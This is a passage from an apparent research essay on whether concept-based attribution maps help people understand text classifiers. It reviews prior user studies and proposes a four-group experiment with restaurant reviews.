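Sun and colleagues tested whether people recognise concepts by showing 42 participants four highlighted examples, one of which belonged to a different concept. On the CEBaB restaurant reviews, participants found the odd one out 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 67 percent for concepts from other methods and 25 percent for guessing. People can therefore recognise many learned concepts, but far from all. Wu and colleagues' concepts have an advantage here because people chose and named them in advance. But only the tests on the model can show whether a reader's idea of service matches what the site holds.

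Predicting the effect of a change is harder. The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating Explainable AI*, which asked people to predict the output for a changed input and found that success was possible but uncommon. Participants could not ask for the effect of changing a concept, which is the main thing a site offers. An explanation that let readers switch the service from bad to good and watch the rating might work better than a coloured map.

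People can also combine only a limited number of parts. As Arora, Pruthi and colleagues report, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people could predict the output of a simple model of property prices when it used two features, but not when it used eight. In both cases, participants failed to correct the model's mistakes. Four concepts fall between those numbers, and each concept map adds a score for every word. Separate maps might make the model easier to follow, or they might only give the reader four times as much to look at.

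It is unknown whether concept-aware attribution maps of text help people. A brief search found no studies in which people used such maps, whether to predict a model's behavior, find its errors or decide when to rely on it.

A suitable experiment would be fairly inexpensive. It could divide participants into four groups: one would see no map, one an ordinary map, one four concept maps, and one four maps from random sites with the same concept labels. The last group would show whether readers benefit from the maps' content or only from the labels. After practising with any maps they were given, participants would predict, with the maps hidden, how the rating changes when an editor rewrites what a new review says about the service.

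Many of the reviews should be ones the model rates incorrectly. Restaurant reviews are easier to judge than fake hotel reviews, and if participants can guess most ratings from the text alone, even a very good map can't help them much. Participants could also say which ratings they would accept, which would show whether the maps make them trust correct ratings more or just trust all ratings more.

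*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) describes a study with images in which participants had to recognise the concepts as well as predict the model's output. Different groups saw 8, 16 or 32 concepts. If a service map fails to help readers, testing recognition separately would show whether they misunderstood the concept or couldn't work out its effect.

Researchers could test the materials on a language model before paying participants, which could reveal confusing instructions or explanations that give away the answer. *ConSim* (2025) automates this kind of test by giving a model short biographies, with plus and minus signs for the concepts that counted for or against a prediction. A language model can't replace the participants, because it can easily keep track of dozens of scores that a person would forget. The hotel study, with 25 people per group, couldn't rule out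 a gain of nine percentage points, so an experiment meant to detect smaller benefits would need considerably larger groups.
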